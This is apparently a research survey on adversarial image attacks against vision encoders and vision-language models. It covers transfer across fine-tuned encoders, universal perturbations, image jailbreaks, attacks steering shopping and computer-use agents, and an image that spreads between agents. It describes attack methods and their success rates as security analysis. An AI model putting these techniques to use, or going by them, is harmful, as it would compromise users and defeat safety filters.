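| Zheng and colleagues | MAE | 94.77 | 95.57 | 94.90 |
| Zheng and colleagues | DINO | 88.13 | 94.32 | 95.90 |
| Ban and Dong | AugReg | 34.39 | 45.63 | 47.83 |
| Ban and Dong | MAE | 94.74 | 95.39 | 95.01 |
| Ban and Dong | DINO | 23.02 | 48.65 | 56.65 |

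Zheng and colleagues conclude that lightweight fine-tuning methods leave a model more exposed because they change the original features less. The results of their attack only weakly support this. Averaged over the three pretraining methods, its success rate was 93.1% after full fine-tuning, 95.2% after LoRA and 95.3% after AdaptFormer. Most of the difference comes from DINO, and about nine tenths of the DINO difference comes from two of the ten datasets. With AugReg, the attack succeeded slightly more often against the fully fine-tuned models than against the others.

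These figures are so close to the 96% error rate of random guessing that any difference between them would be hard to see. Ban and Dong's weaker attack is more informative because its error rates are far below that ceiling, except in the MAE rows. For DINO, the error rate after LoRA is more than double the rate after full fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues also tested an encoder whose pretraining included adversarial images. Attacks on it succeeded much less often, and their success rate was almost 10 points higher after LoRA than after full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to protect against weak attacks but do little against strong ones.

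*SW-ProxyCE* (2026) directly compares linear probing with full fine-tuning, but in attacks on encoders for EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. At the middle of three attack strengths, victims trained by linear probing had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 25.5%, against 49.5% for fully fine-tuned victims. Some of that gap may have existed before the attack. Between the weakest and the strongest attack, the two groups lost similar amounts, with linear probing falling from 34.7% to 21.6% and full fine-tuning from 54.9% to 42.7%. Brain signals are also very different from photographs, so the results may not carry over to vision encoders.

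Evidence from image models suggests that retraining the final layer alone can't counter an attack on the encoder. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) kept the encoder frozen and trained only the linear classifier on adversarial images. Two attacks, AdvEncoder and Ban and Dong's perturbation, still succeeded more than half the time on average. Because most of the network is unchanged, an attacker who has the original encoder is close to having white-box access to the fine-tuned model.

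Training for longer does not reliably help either. Ban and Dong tracked a model's accuracy as it trained on STL-10. After five training passes, it was 95.4% on normal images and 55.0% on altered ones. By the nineteenth pass, accuracy on normal images had risen by 1.6 points, while accuracy on altered images had dropped to 29.0%. They saw a similar trade-off on a dataset of cats and dogs. A developer who trains until accuracy on normal images peaks could therefore end up with a more vulnerable model than one who stops earlier.

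The success rates above come from classifiers and are more likely to overestimate the risk for robots than to underestimate it. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* attributes its success on fine-tuned encoders to how little their weights change, since pretraining has already brought them close to a good solution. That explanation is especially plausible for its own test, because nine of STL-10's ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10, which the encoders had been trained on. Robot control seems to require larger changes, as the heavy retraining of OpenVLA's encoders suggests. An encoder retrained that much has probably moved further from the public version, which would make an attack less likely to survive.

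### Why disrupting features is easier than choosing the output

A classifier divides its feature space into regions, one for each answer, and fine-tuning moves the boundaries. An altered image that barely crossed a boundary in the pretrained model may end up back on the correct side. Zhou, Hu and colleagues show this happening in plots of the features. The AdvEncoder attack pushes altered images far from all normal ones, so that a modest change in the boundaries doesn't affect how they are classified.

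Ban and Dong's results show the same trade-off. On one convolutional network, a standard universal perturbation, designed to push images across the pretrained classifier's boundaries, caused errors on 88% of images from the pretraining dataset but only 44% on the downstream tasks. The basic version of their own attack, which disrupts the lowest layers and ignores the boundaries, caused errors on 37% of the pretraining images and 67% downstream. An attacker who chose between the two by testing them on the public model would pick the one that transfers worse.

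*Smart App Attack* (2022), a study of models inside Android apps, reports a similar failure for a different kind of attack. Images made by analysing the pretrained model's decision boundary did badly against models fine-tuned to recognise flowers, because that task was too different from the pretrained model's. The paper's own attack had a success rate at least 133% higher.

Imitating the features of another image is a better way to control the answer, and the linear model from Lu and colleagues' proof helps to explain why. Suppose the altered image x̃ and a threat image x* have identical features in the public encoder. In the fine-tuned victim, the linear parts cancel:

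$$f_v(\tilde x) - f_v(x^*) = e(\tilde x) - e(x^*)$$

The matrix A no longer appears, so a small σ_min does not matter. However much fine-tuning stretches, shrinks or rotates the features, it does so equally for both images, so only the residual can separate them.

But the residual is a bigger obstacle here than it is for simple disruption. The two images may show completely different things, so their residuals probably differ more than those of an image and its slightly altered copy. The attacker also has less room for error. In a task with ten classes, an attacker who only wants a mistake can accept any of nine answers, so the residual spoils the attack only if it moves the features back to the correct class. An attacker who wants a particular answer fails if the residual moves the features into any of the other nine classes.

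Controlling a model's output is even harder when the attacker must use the same pattern on every image. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* compared its generator, which tailors the noise to each image, with one fixed noise pattern for all images. Averaged over seven frozen encoders, the tailored noise produced the threat image's label more than 99.9% of the time on each of three datasets. The fixed pattern did so 76% of the time on one dataset, 35% on another and 9% on the third. An attacker who uses a printed patch against many robots is therefore much more likely to make them fail than to make them do something specific.

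## Can one altered image make many vision-language models err?

One altered image can make several VLMs err if they all contain the encoder the attacker targeted. In that case, changes too small to notice almost completely ruin LLaVA models' captions. The effect is usually weaker and much less predictable when the models' encoders are only from the same family as the targeted one or come from different developers. Even so, some closed commercial models gave wrong captions for most altered images in a 2026 test.

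An attacker could alter one picture that many models will load, such as a photograph on a web page. A more ambitious attacker could look for a universal perturbation, a single pattern of changes that causes errors when added to many different images. The errors discussed here are untargeted, meaning that the attacker causes wrong captions, wrong answers or failed searches, but not jailbreaks or outputs of the attacker's choosing. A perturbation size of 4/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, changes by at most 4.

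### Attacking the encoder inside the model

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) alters each image using only the target model's vision encoder, without access to its language model or knowledge of the task. CLIP produces one vector for each square of an image and one "class token" that summarises the whole image. Earlier attacks often distorted the class token, which image classifiers rely on. LLaVA's language model receives only the vectors for the squares, so VEAttack instead turns those vectors away from their original directions.

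Mei and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this choice. They estimate that an attack shifts the vectors for the N squares, taken together, by at most about 3/√N as much as it shifts the class token. For a 224-pixel image with 256 squares, that is 3/16, or 19%. To get the factor of 3, they assume that a weight matrix has a norm close to 1, but they measured 1.23 in LLaVA-1.5, which raises the limit to about 25%. They also treat attention as nearly uniform in the proof, which is a large simplification.

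Their experiment is better evidence. It used CIDEr, which scores how closely a caption matches those written by people. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 115.5 on clean photographs from the COCO dataset. At 4/255, attacking the class token lowered the score to 25.5, attacking both kinds of vector lowered it to 10.5, and attacking only the squares lowered it to 7.1.

The damage must also pass through the projector. Mei and colleagues report that the smallest singular value of LLaVA-1.5's projector is about 0.6. If this projector were a single matrix, it would pass on at least 60% of any shift in the features. It has two layers, so this bound doesn't strictly apply, but the captions show that the damage does get through.

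The attack worked about equally well on other models whose encoder the attacker had. At 4/255, it cut the caption score from 119.2 to 6.5 for the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 79.7 to 3.7 for OpenFlamingo-9B, another open VLM. With the perturbation halved to 2/255, LLaVA-1.5-7B still scored only 10.8.

The altered images harmed question answering less than captioning. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 38.4% on VQAv2, a set of general questions about photographs, and from 37.1% to 10.1% on TextVQA, a set of questions about text in pictures. Mei and colleagues found that the model attends more to the user's words when it answers VQAv2 questions than when it writes captions. A model can also guess many answers from the question alone, so accuracy on VQAv2 would probably not fall to zero even with a blank image.

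One altered image can spoil several tasks at once. Mei and colleagues compared VEAttack with an attack that had full access to LLaVA-1.5-7B and targeted its answers to VQAv2 questions. The targeted attack did more harm on VQAv2, lowering accuracy to 25.3%, but the captioning score on the same images was still 58.5, compared with 7.1 under VEAttack. VEAttack is therefore the greater shared threat to agents that use the same encoder for different tasks.

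### One pattern for every picture

VEAttack needs a new perturbation for each image. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made one perturbation for all images and tested it on encoders the attacker had never used. An earlier universal perturbation, Doubly-UAP, also worked across images and tasks, but Huang and colleagues class it as a white-box attack because it needs the victim's own encoder.

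X-Transfer draws on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 public CLIP-type encoders. Using the whole pool at every step would be slow, so the method picks a few encoders each time and adjusts the pattern to disrupt their features. It treats the choice as a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who must decide which slot machines to play. Each encoder i gets the score

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

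Here R_i is a running average of the similarity between the encoder's features for clean and altered images, n_i is the number of times the method has picked that encoder, and n is the total number of picks. The method next picks the encoders with the highest scores. For example, suppose that after 1,000 picks encoder A has a similarity of 0.6 and 100 picks, while encoder B has a similarity of 0.5 and 20 picks. Their scores are about 0.97 and 1.33, so the method picks B first, although the pattern currently fools B slightly more than A. The rule favours encoders that the pattern fools less, but it also ensures that the method keeps returning to encoders it has rarely picked.

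The size of the encoder pool matters more than the rule for choosing encoders from it. Huang and colleagues measured success as the share of the clean score that the attack removes, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. At a perturbation size of 12/255, they averaged the results over eight image-classification datasets and nine victim encoders. A pattern made on a single encoder removed 48.4% of accuracy, and one made with a pool of 16 removed 69.2%. Picking encoders from that pool at random lowered this to 66.9%. A pattern made with a pool of 64 removed 75.6% of accuracy and 71.8% of the score for finding a picture's caption.

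None of the nine victims was in the pool, but the 64-encoder pool includes a SigLIP model and several MetaCLIP models, some trained on the same data as the SigLIP and MetaCLIP victims. The 16-encoder pool has no SigLIP or MetaCLIP models. Part of the gain from the larger pool may therefore come from including encoders more closely related to the victims, rather than from having more encoders.

The pattern harmed complete VLMs less than bare encoders. With the 64-encoder pool, it cut LLaVA's caption score on COCO by 29.6% and OpenFlamingo-3B's by 53.3%, although Huang and colleagues list the same encoder and input size for both. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 also share an encoder, a version of EVA-CLIP, but their scores fell by 28.6% and 64.1%. On VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.0%, while BLIP-2's fell by 67.3%. Different input sizes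 may explain some of the gap between these two, since the pattern had to be stretched to fit.

Huang and colleagues also made visible patches, which matter more for physical attacks. The patch from the 64-encoder pool removed 96.0% of classification accuracy, and the patch from the 16-encoder pool removed 49.9%. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of pool size, because the patches could vary in area, with a penalty for larger ones, and that penalty was a third as strong for the 64-encoder pool. The more effective patch may have covered more of the picture.

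### Adversarially trained encoders make better surrogates

Some developers train encoders on adversarial images to make them harder to fool, as with TeCoA and FARE, two versions of CLIP. Mei and colleagues found that attackers can use these encoders to make altered images that are better at fooling other VLMs. They made altered images on ordinary CLIP, TeCoA and FARE, then tested them on VLMs with other encoders. The table gives caption scores on COCO at a perturbation size of 16/255.

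| Victim | Clean | Attack made on CLIP | Attack made on TeCoA | Attack made on FARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 96.7 | 55.2 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 132.3 | 124.9 | 96.4 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 138.5 | 131.2 | 102.7 | 101.4 |

For mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, the ordinary attack barely mattered, while the attack made on FARE removed 33.5% and 26.8% of the score.

The same asymmetry appears between CLIP and its adversarially trained versions, FARE and TeCoA. At 8/255, images made on CLIP lowered the score of a LLaVA model that used FARE only from 102.4 to 100.4. In the other direction, images made on FARE cut the score of the ordinary LLaVA from 115.5 to 38.7, and images made on TeCoA cut it to 22.1.

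Mei and colleagues attribute this to the features each encoder relies on. An ordinary encoder uses fragile features that a small change can disrupt, but other encoders may not use them. Adversarial training suppresses those features, so an attacker has to disturb something more basic about the image, which other encoders probably use too. Their measurements fit this account, since images made on FARE changed CLIP's features a lot, but images made on CLIP hardly changed FARE's. A laboratory that publishes a robust encoder as a defence may therefore also give attackers a better surrogate.

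A large, high-quality encoder isn't necessarily a good surrogate. Mei and colleagues also made altered images using the encoders of mPLUG-Owl2 and Qwen-VL, again at 16/255. These images cut the source models' caption scores to 9.1 and 19.3 but barely affected other models. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, scored 114.5 and 119.4, about the same as on clean images. The three encoders' features formed separate clusters when plotted, and Mei and colleagues suggest that large VLMs develop specialised features that other models don't share.

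### Aiming at what the caption describes

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, asked why attacks on encoders transfer badly between different VLMs. They compared the image squares that different models treat as most important. For LLaVA and CLIP ViT-L/14, the overlap between the top fifth of squares was 0.112, where 1 means complete agreement, and two random selections of that size would overlap by about 0.11. An attacker who concentrates on the squares the encoder highlights may therefore miss the ones the language model uses.

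Their attack starts from a short description of the picture. The Grad-ECLIP method finds the squares that best match the description, and these overlapped with LLaVA's by 0.223, twice as much. The attack then concentrates its changes on those squares and pushes their features away from the objects named in the description. It needs no access to the victim model, not even to query it.

With CLIP ViT-L/14 as the surrogate, a judge model rated the attack successful on 55.4% of captions from LLaVA-1.5, 39.0% from Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% from InternVL3. The best earlier method reached 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6%. Neither Qwen2.5-VL nor InternVL3 uses the surrogate's weights, but both encoders are related to CLIP. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-VL's encoder from scratch, starting with a CLIP-style stage. The encoder in InternVL3-8B, the version Zhang and colleagues tested, started from CLIP ViT-L weights, which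 later training changed.

Two features of the test make the figures look stronger than they are. The perturbation size of 8/255 is an average over the image, and the attack concentrates most of the change in the chosen squares. If those squares covered a quarter of the picture evenly, their pixels could change by up to 27/255, while the earlier methods had to stay within 8/255 everywhere. The judge may also count ordinary variation between captions as success. The weakest attack on LLaVA left the average match between caption and image almost the same as for unaltered images (0.3153 against 0.3151), but the judge counted 17.6% of the captions as successes.

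An older attack in the same comparison succeeded on 97.0% of OpenFlamingo's captions but only 41.8% of LLaVA-1.5's, although both models use CLIP ViT-L/14. One possible reason is that OpenFlamingo uses the 224-pixel version of this encoder, while LLaVA-1.5 normally uses the 336-pixel version, which has different weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested closed models with a stronger version of the attack that used three CLIP surrogates. It succeeded on 80.0% of captions from GPT-4o, 66.8% from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 81.7% from GPT-5.4. The newer OpenAI model was no more resistant than the older one. The attack can therefore transfer to closed models, but the reason is unclear because their encoders are undisclosed.

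A wrong diagnosis may do more harm than a wrong caption. In a smaller test with 100 chest X-rays, GPT-4.1 misdiagnosed 61% of the altered images. Zhang and colleagues counted any misdiagnosis as a successful attack, so the 61% may include mistakes that GPT-4.1 would have made on the original images.

### When the attacker also changes the text

Attacks on image search often alter the caption as well as the picture, so their success rates can be mistaken for evidence about the altered image alone. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed one word of each caption and altered the image by at most 2/255. Their surrogate was ALBEF, an image-and-text model with a different design from CLIP. The attack stopped a CLIP model from ranking a correct caption first in 52.5% of the cases it had got right. A basic attack on the image alone succeeded in 8.3% of cases, and one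 on the text alone in 29.2%.

The image contributes more when the attacker can change it more. With the number of changed words held at one, raising the image perturbation size from 1/255 to 16/255 increased the failure rate from 47.6% to 72.2%.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 whether the altered pictures and captions matched, and reported success rates of 56.4% and 45.2%. These rates are weak evidence about the image attack because the replacement word in a caption could have any meaning. A changed caption may therefore no longer describe the picture, and a model that answers "no" may be right.

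### Results by degree of sharing

In the table, "family" means that both encoders had CLIP-style training but have separately trained weights. Caption results are CIDEr scores on COCO unless otherwise noted in the row.

| What surrogate and victim share | Surrogate → victim | Size | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | CLIP → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4/255 | Captions 115.5 → 7.1 (−94%) | Mei and colleagues |
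| Same weights | CLIP → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4/255 | VQAv2 answers 74.5% → 38.4% (−48%) | Mei and colleagues |
| Same weights | CLIP → OpenFlamingo-9B | 4/255 | Captions 79.7 → 3.7 (−95%) | Mei and colleagues |
| Common ancestor | FARE → LLaVA-1.5-7B with CLIP | 8/255 | Captions 115.5 → 38.7 (−66%) | Mei and colleagues |
| Common ancestor | CLIP → LLaVA-1.5-7B with FARE | 8/255 | Captions 102.4 → 100.4 (−2%) | Mei and colleagues |
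| Common ancestor | CLIP → InternVL3 | 8/255 on average | 41.2% of captions judged wrong | Zhang and colleagues |
| Same encoder name, weights uncertain | CLIP → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8/255 on average | 55.4% of captions judged wrong | Zhang and colleagues |
| Family | 64 encoders → nine other encoders | 12/255, universal | Classification accuracy −76% | Huang and colleagues |
| Family | 64 encoders → LLaVA | 12/255, universal | Captions −30% | Huang and colleagues |
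| Family | 64 encoders → BLIP-2 | 12/255, universal | Captions −64% | Huang and colleagues |
| Family | CLIP → Qwen-VL | 16/255 | Captions 138.5 → 131.2 (−5%) | Mei and colleagues |
| Family | FARE → Qwen-VL | 16/255 | Captions 138.5 → 101.4 (−27%) | Mei and colleagues |
| Family | CLIP → Qwen2.5-VL | 8/255 on average | 39.0% of captions judged wrong | Zhang and colleagues |
| Neither | ALBEF → CLIP | 2/255, image only | 8.3% of searches fail | Ren and colleagues |
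| Unknown | Three CLIP encoders → GPT-4o | 8/255 on average | 80.0% of captions judged wrong | Zhang and colleagues |
| Unknown | Three CLIP encoders → Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8/255 on average | 66.8% of captions judged wrong | Zhang and colleagues |
| Unknown | Three CLIP encoders → GPT-5.4 | 8/255 on average | 81.7% of captions judged wrong | Zhang and colleagues |

The attacks with the same weights damaged captions the most and made the smallest changes to the images. Comparisons further down the table are rougher because the attacks, perturbation sizes and measures of success all differ.

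These results are for each model separately, but two models with high enough failure rates must fail on some of the same images. If they fail on shares a and b of the same set of images, both fail on at least a + b − 1 of the set. For GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, this minimum is 0.800 + 0.817 − 1, or about 62%, provided that both models received the same images. For Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, a + b − 1 is negative, so their separate rates are compatible with no joint failures.

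## Can one altered image give an attacker control over many agents?

One altered image can make several commercial models mistake a panda for a dog. Controlling what many models say or do with one image is much harder. Such an image usually works on the models the attacker optimised it for but often fails on others, even those with an identical encoder.

The attacks discussed here are all targeted, but their goals differ. Some aim to make a model describe a picture as something else. Jailbreaks aim to make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Attacks on agents may aim to cause a particular action, such as buying an overpriced product.

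### A jailbreak study of more than 40 models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine et al., 2025) tested whether an image that jailbreaks one VLM also jailbreaks others. It used more than 40 open VLMs, mostly from the Prismatic family, which combines CLIP, SigLIP or a DINOv2–SigLIP pair with various language models. Prismatic's developers left the encoders frozen, so many of these VLMs have identical encoder weights, which makes them a good test of whether sharing an encoder is enough for a jailbreak to transfer.

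The attack requires full access to one or more VLMs. It adjusts an image x to make a chosen set of harmful answers as likely as possible:

$$\max_{x}\; \sum_{m}\sum_{n} \log p_m(\text{answer}_n \mid \text{question}_n,\, x)$$

Here m indexes the attacked VLMs, and n indexes pairs of harmful questions and answers. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and helpful the VLMs' actual answers were.

Schaeffer and colleagues attacked 30 VLMs one at a time. Every image jailbroke the VLM it was made for, but none jailbroke any other, even one with the same encoder or language model. They then optimised single images against groups of eight VLMs. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it.

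Attacking eight models took about as many optimisation steps as attacking one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that an image gives the attacker too much freedom. There are roughly 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images of the size they used, compared with about 10 to the power of 100 possible text strings in a well-known text jailbreak. An attacker can therefore find an image that works on eight particular models but not on models in general.

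The attack showed some transfer, but only between nearly identical VLMs. The attacked model in this test combined CLIP ViT-L/14 with the language model Vicuna. The other models started from the same encoder, language model and projector weights but differed in one detail of their training.

| Difference from the attacked model | Score under attack | Score without attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 87.5% | Not compared |
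| Extra training data | 40–60% | About 15% |
| Three passes through the training data instead of one | About 40% | About 30% |
| Two training stages instead of one | No transfer | Not compared |

In the last row, training the projector alone in a first stage was enough to stop the jailbreak, even though the encoders were identical. LLaVA's developers also used this two-stage training.

An attacker who has many models closely related to the target can do better. When Schaeffer and colleagues optimised an image on eight of these near-identical VLMs, it jailbroke the ninth almost as well as possible, except when the ninth was the two-stage model. A popular open VLM with many public fine-tuned versions could be vulnerable to this attack.

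### A study that reports broad transfer

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Multi-Faceted Attack*. They report that images optimised on one encoder transfer broadly to other VLMs, which they call a "monoculture-style vulnerability".

Their attack combines a reworded version of the harmful request, text meant to mislead the filters that screen questions and answers, and an image altered so that its features resemble those of a malicious instruction. Human judges rated the attack successful in 58.5% of cases, averaged over 17 VLMs. Yang and colleagues report an average of 52.8% for the nine commercial models, but the rates they list for each model average 52.2%.

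These headline figures are weak evidence of what the image contributes. GPTFuzzer, an older text-only attack, averaged 54.3% on the 15 models where the study reports results for it, and the combined attack averaged 57.7% on the same 15. The combined attack's lead comes entirely from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, three OpenAI models on which GPTFuzzer never succeeded. GPTFuzzer did slightly better on the other twelve. Yang and colleagues attribute its failures on the newer OpenAI models to content filters, which their own attack is designed to get past with text.

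They did test the image separately on six open models, using MiniGPT-4 as the surrogate. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Victim | No attack | Image alone | Reworded request alone | All three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | 32.5 | 90.0 | 72.5 | 100.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 77.5 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 35.0 |
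| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0 | 47.5 | 62.5 | 82.5 |
| Llama-3.2-11B Vision | 10.0 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 57.5 |
| Average without MiniGPT-4 | 14.5 | 53.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 |

The published success rates, averaged over all six models, are 59.6% for the image alone and 63.3% for the reworded request alone, but these averages include the surrogate. Without it, the image alone still raised the success rate from 14.5% to 53.5%. The comparison has no randomly altered image as a control, so any unusual picture might have caused part of that rise. The image also matters less once the attacker can write the text, since adding the image and the filter-evading text to the reworded request raised the average by only six points.

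The image's share of the result on commercial models is unknown, because the separate test covered only open models. Yang and colleagues also say that one image achieved a 44.3% success rate on nine models it was not made for, but that figure comes from the combined attack, so the text also contributed to it.

The open-model test also doesn't show that shared weights are the cause, because the models' encoders were trained separately. MiniGPT-4 uses a version of EVA-CLIP, LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP, and NVLM uses InternViT. The attack must have worked because of something else these encoders have in common.

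### How both findings can be right

Schaeffer and colleagues note that optimising the image differently might have produced different results, and they do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible.

Some members of the same team later offered an explanation for their failure. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, start with two networks that compute the same function but represent their inputs differently inside. The first network's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal features and w a list of weights. The second uses the features Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, so Q cancels and the outputs are always equal. Any change to the input x therefore affects both networks equally. But if an attacker adds a change δ directly to the features, the outputs change by different amounts:

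$$\Delta_1 = w\cdot\delta, \qquad \Delta_2 = w\cdot(Q\,\delta)$$

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the best attack on the first network affects the second only about √(2/(πH)) as much on average. For H = 4,096, the length of a visual token in LLaVA-1.5, that is about 1.2%. The effect is equally likely to help or harm the second network.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts on a VLM's language model much as δ does, because each projector maps image features differently. They compared the features of 100 images after the projector and found that no two VLMs had similar features. When they bypassed the encoder and projector and optimised the visual tokens directly against the language model, the jailbreaks did transfer. Text jailbreaks also transferred between Prismatic VLMs, with success rates of up to 100% on some models. They found some evidence of stronger transfer between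 VLMs with the same language model, but little evidence that sharing an encoder made a difference.

A random rotation is only a rough model of how two projectors differ, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks may differ in other ways. Real projectors also share a goal, since each learns to present a picture of a dog so that its language model can recognise a dog. A change that gives an image a recognisable meaning should therefore survive a change of projector better than a pattern that triggers certain words in one model. This may be why Yang's attack, which gives the image the features of an instruction, transfers better than Schaeffer's, which optimises for any pattern that produces the chosen answers.

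A third jailbreak study supports this explanation. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) made a jailbreak image using a single surrogate model. Their method rewards answers for having the right meaning rather than the exact words, and favours robust shapes over fine pixel patterns. They report that it outperforms earlier image-optimisation attacks on models not used to make the image. The failures Schaeffer reported may therefore partly reflect the method of attack. However, while optimising the image, Cui and colleagues also reword the harmful requests to encourage compliance, so the wording may matter here too.

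Attacks that only change what a picture seems to show fit the same pattern. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives the panda example, in which the chatbots of three companies all described the altered picture as a dog. The chatbots also described an altered picture of a pizza in terms of elephants. These are selected examples, so they show that such joint failures occur but not how often.

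*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a similar attack developed using several public CLIP models. Claude Opus 4.6 was shown a picture of a woman and a copy altered to match the features of a man, and it insisted that they were two different people.

The success rate of these attacks depends heavily on how success is defined. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) compares attacks crafted on CLIP models by how closely the victim model's description of the image matches the one the attacker intended. Success rates fall as the required match gets closer, and many approach zero at the strictest level. Even when an attack counts as a success, the description often keeps details of the original image, so the attacker's control is incomplete.

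### Agents that browse and shop

An agent that misdescribes a picture won't necessarily do what the attacker wants. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the attacker's influence over the description carries through to the agent's actions. They wrote 200 tasks for agents on simulated shopping, classified-advertising and forum sites. The attacker is an ordinary user who can alter one picture that fills less than 5% of the page, such as the photo of their own product, by up to 16/256 per colour value. The attacker might want the agent to misidentify a product's colour or add the product to the shopping cart.

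One version of the attack uses four public CLIP encoders and needs no access to the agent's own model. It alters the picture to move its features towards a text chosen by the attacker. Against an agent based on GPT-4o, the attack achieved the attacker's goal in 10% of tasks. When GPT-4o first captioned each picture, 38% of the captions carried the attacker's message, and the attack succeeded in 19% of tasks. These rates would be lower in real use, because every test started on a page where the agent would encounter the altered picture.

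The attack is difficult partly because the picture is small. In a separate simulation, the attack's success rate ranged from 13%, when a small picture appeared on a large page with text describing the original picture, to 55%, when a larger picture appeared on a small page without such text. Phone apps may therefore be more vulnerable than full-sized web pages.

The attack worked much better when the agent relied on a public captioning model whose weights the attacker had, with 92% of the captions carrying the attacker's message. The attacker achieved their goal in 31% of tasks with GPT-4o and 67% with the older GPT-4V. A shared captioner gives an attacker more direct control than a shared encoder because it outputs text, which any language model can process without a projector. But since 31% and 67% add up to less than 100%, the two agents may have failed on entirely different tasks.

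Wu and colleagues also tested an agent with a second model that checks its work and can make it try again. When the checker received a clean caption, the attack's success rate fell from 31% to 25%. When the checker also received the altered caption, the rate rose to 36%. This is a small common-mode failure within one agent, since the same altered caption affected both the agent and its checker.

*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026) studied shopping agents that should choose the cheaper of two products. In the attack, a merchant alters the photo of the more expensive one. When the merchant had access to the agent's own model to make the image, the agent chose the more expensive product in about 80% of cases, compared with 4% without an attack. Images made using a single open VLM succeeded in only 9–13% of cases against GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using two open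 VLMs together raised this to 35–41%.

The higher range is weaker evidence of control than it looks, because an agent that picked at random would choose the expensive product half the time. Confusion alone could therefore produce the 41% rate, but it would not explain the 80% rate. The test was also simpler than real shopping, since the agent made a single choice from a screenshot whose layout the attacker knew. The three commercial models are now several generations old.

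### Agents that operate a computer

An attacker has the most precise control when they can make an agent write and run a program of their choice. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MIP against Agent* on agents that control a Windows computer through screenshots. They placed an altered region in the desktop background or in a social media post, where it covered about a seventh of the screen. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent's output exactly matched the harmful program.

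An image made for one task and one screenshot worked every time on that pair but never on a different screenshot. Aichberger and colleagues then optimised images over 12 tasks and 12 screenshots. When the model always output its most likely next word, these images succeeded every time on new tasks and screenshots, and in 40–98% of cases after a change in the software that labels the buttons and text on the screen. When the model's word choice was more random, they succeeded on new tasks and screenshots in 75–90% of cases.

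An attacker can target several known VLMs with one image, but can't count on it working on another model, even a closely related one. Aichberger and colleagues optimised one image on three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision and achieved success rates of at least 92% on all three. The image failed on a fourth version, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, even though the three included the instruction-tuned version of that model. It made the fourth model only slightly more likely to produce the harmful program.

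Aichberger and colleagues argue that the threat remains serious because such agents may have hundreds of millions of users, so a success rate of one in a million could still compromise hundreds of computers. Their argument is most convincing if many of those users run the same open VLM. They do not show that the success rate would reach even one in a million on other models.

### An image that spreads between agents

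In the previous attacks, each agent has to come across the image on its own. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulates agents that pass it to each other. Each agent has a VLM, a short chat history and an album of recent pictures. In every round, the agents form pairs. One agent in each pair uses a frozen CLIP encoder to pick the picture from its album that best matches its plan, then asks its partner a question about it. The partner answers and saves the picture in its own album.

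The attacker's image has to do two things. CLIP must select it whatever the agent's plan, and the VLM must respond to it with a particular harmful question or answer. If c_t is the share of agents that hold the image in round t, then on average

$$c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\, c_t\,(1-c_t)$$

Here β is the chance that an agent with the image passes it to a partner without it, and γ is the chance that an agent loses the image in a given round as new pictures replace old ones. The factor of one half appears because there are half as many pairs as agents. If β is at most 2γ, the image dies out. Otherwise the share of agents with the image settles at 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% for β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1. Early growth is exponential, so in the ideal case reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

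In simulations with 256 LLaVA-1.5 agents, about 98% or more were producing the harmful text by round 24. Gu and colleagues also simulated a million agents, and almost all of them had produced the text before round 32. To save computation, they began that run with the image in 1,024 albums instead of one. By their formula, starting with one would have taken about 14 more rounds.

All the agents in these simulations ran the same VLM. In another test, half ran LLaVA-1.5 and half InstructBLIP, and nearly all of both groups fell to the attack, but Gu and colleagues had optimised the image on both models. The test shows that one image can work against agents running different models if the attacker knows those models in advance. It doesn't show that the image would work on an unfamiliar model. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026), a study of defences, also uses the same VLM for all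 128 agents and notes that this makes the attack spread more easily.

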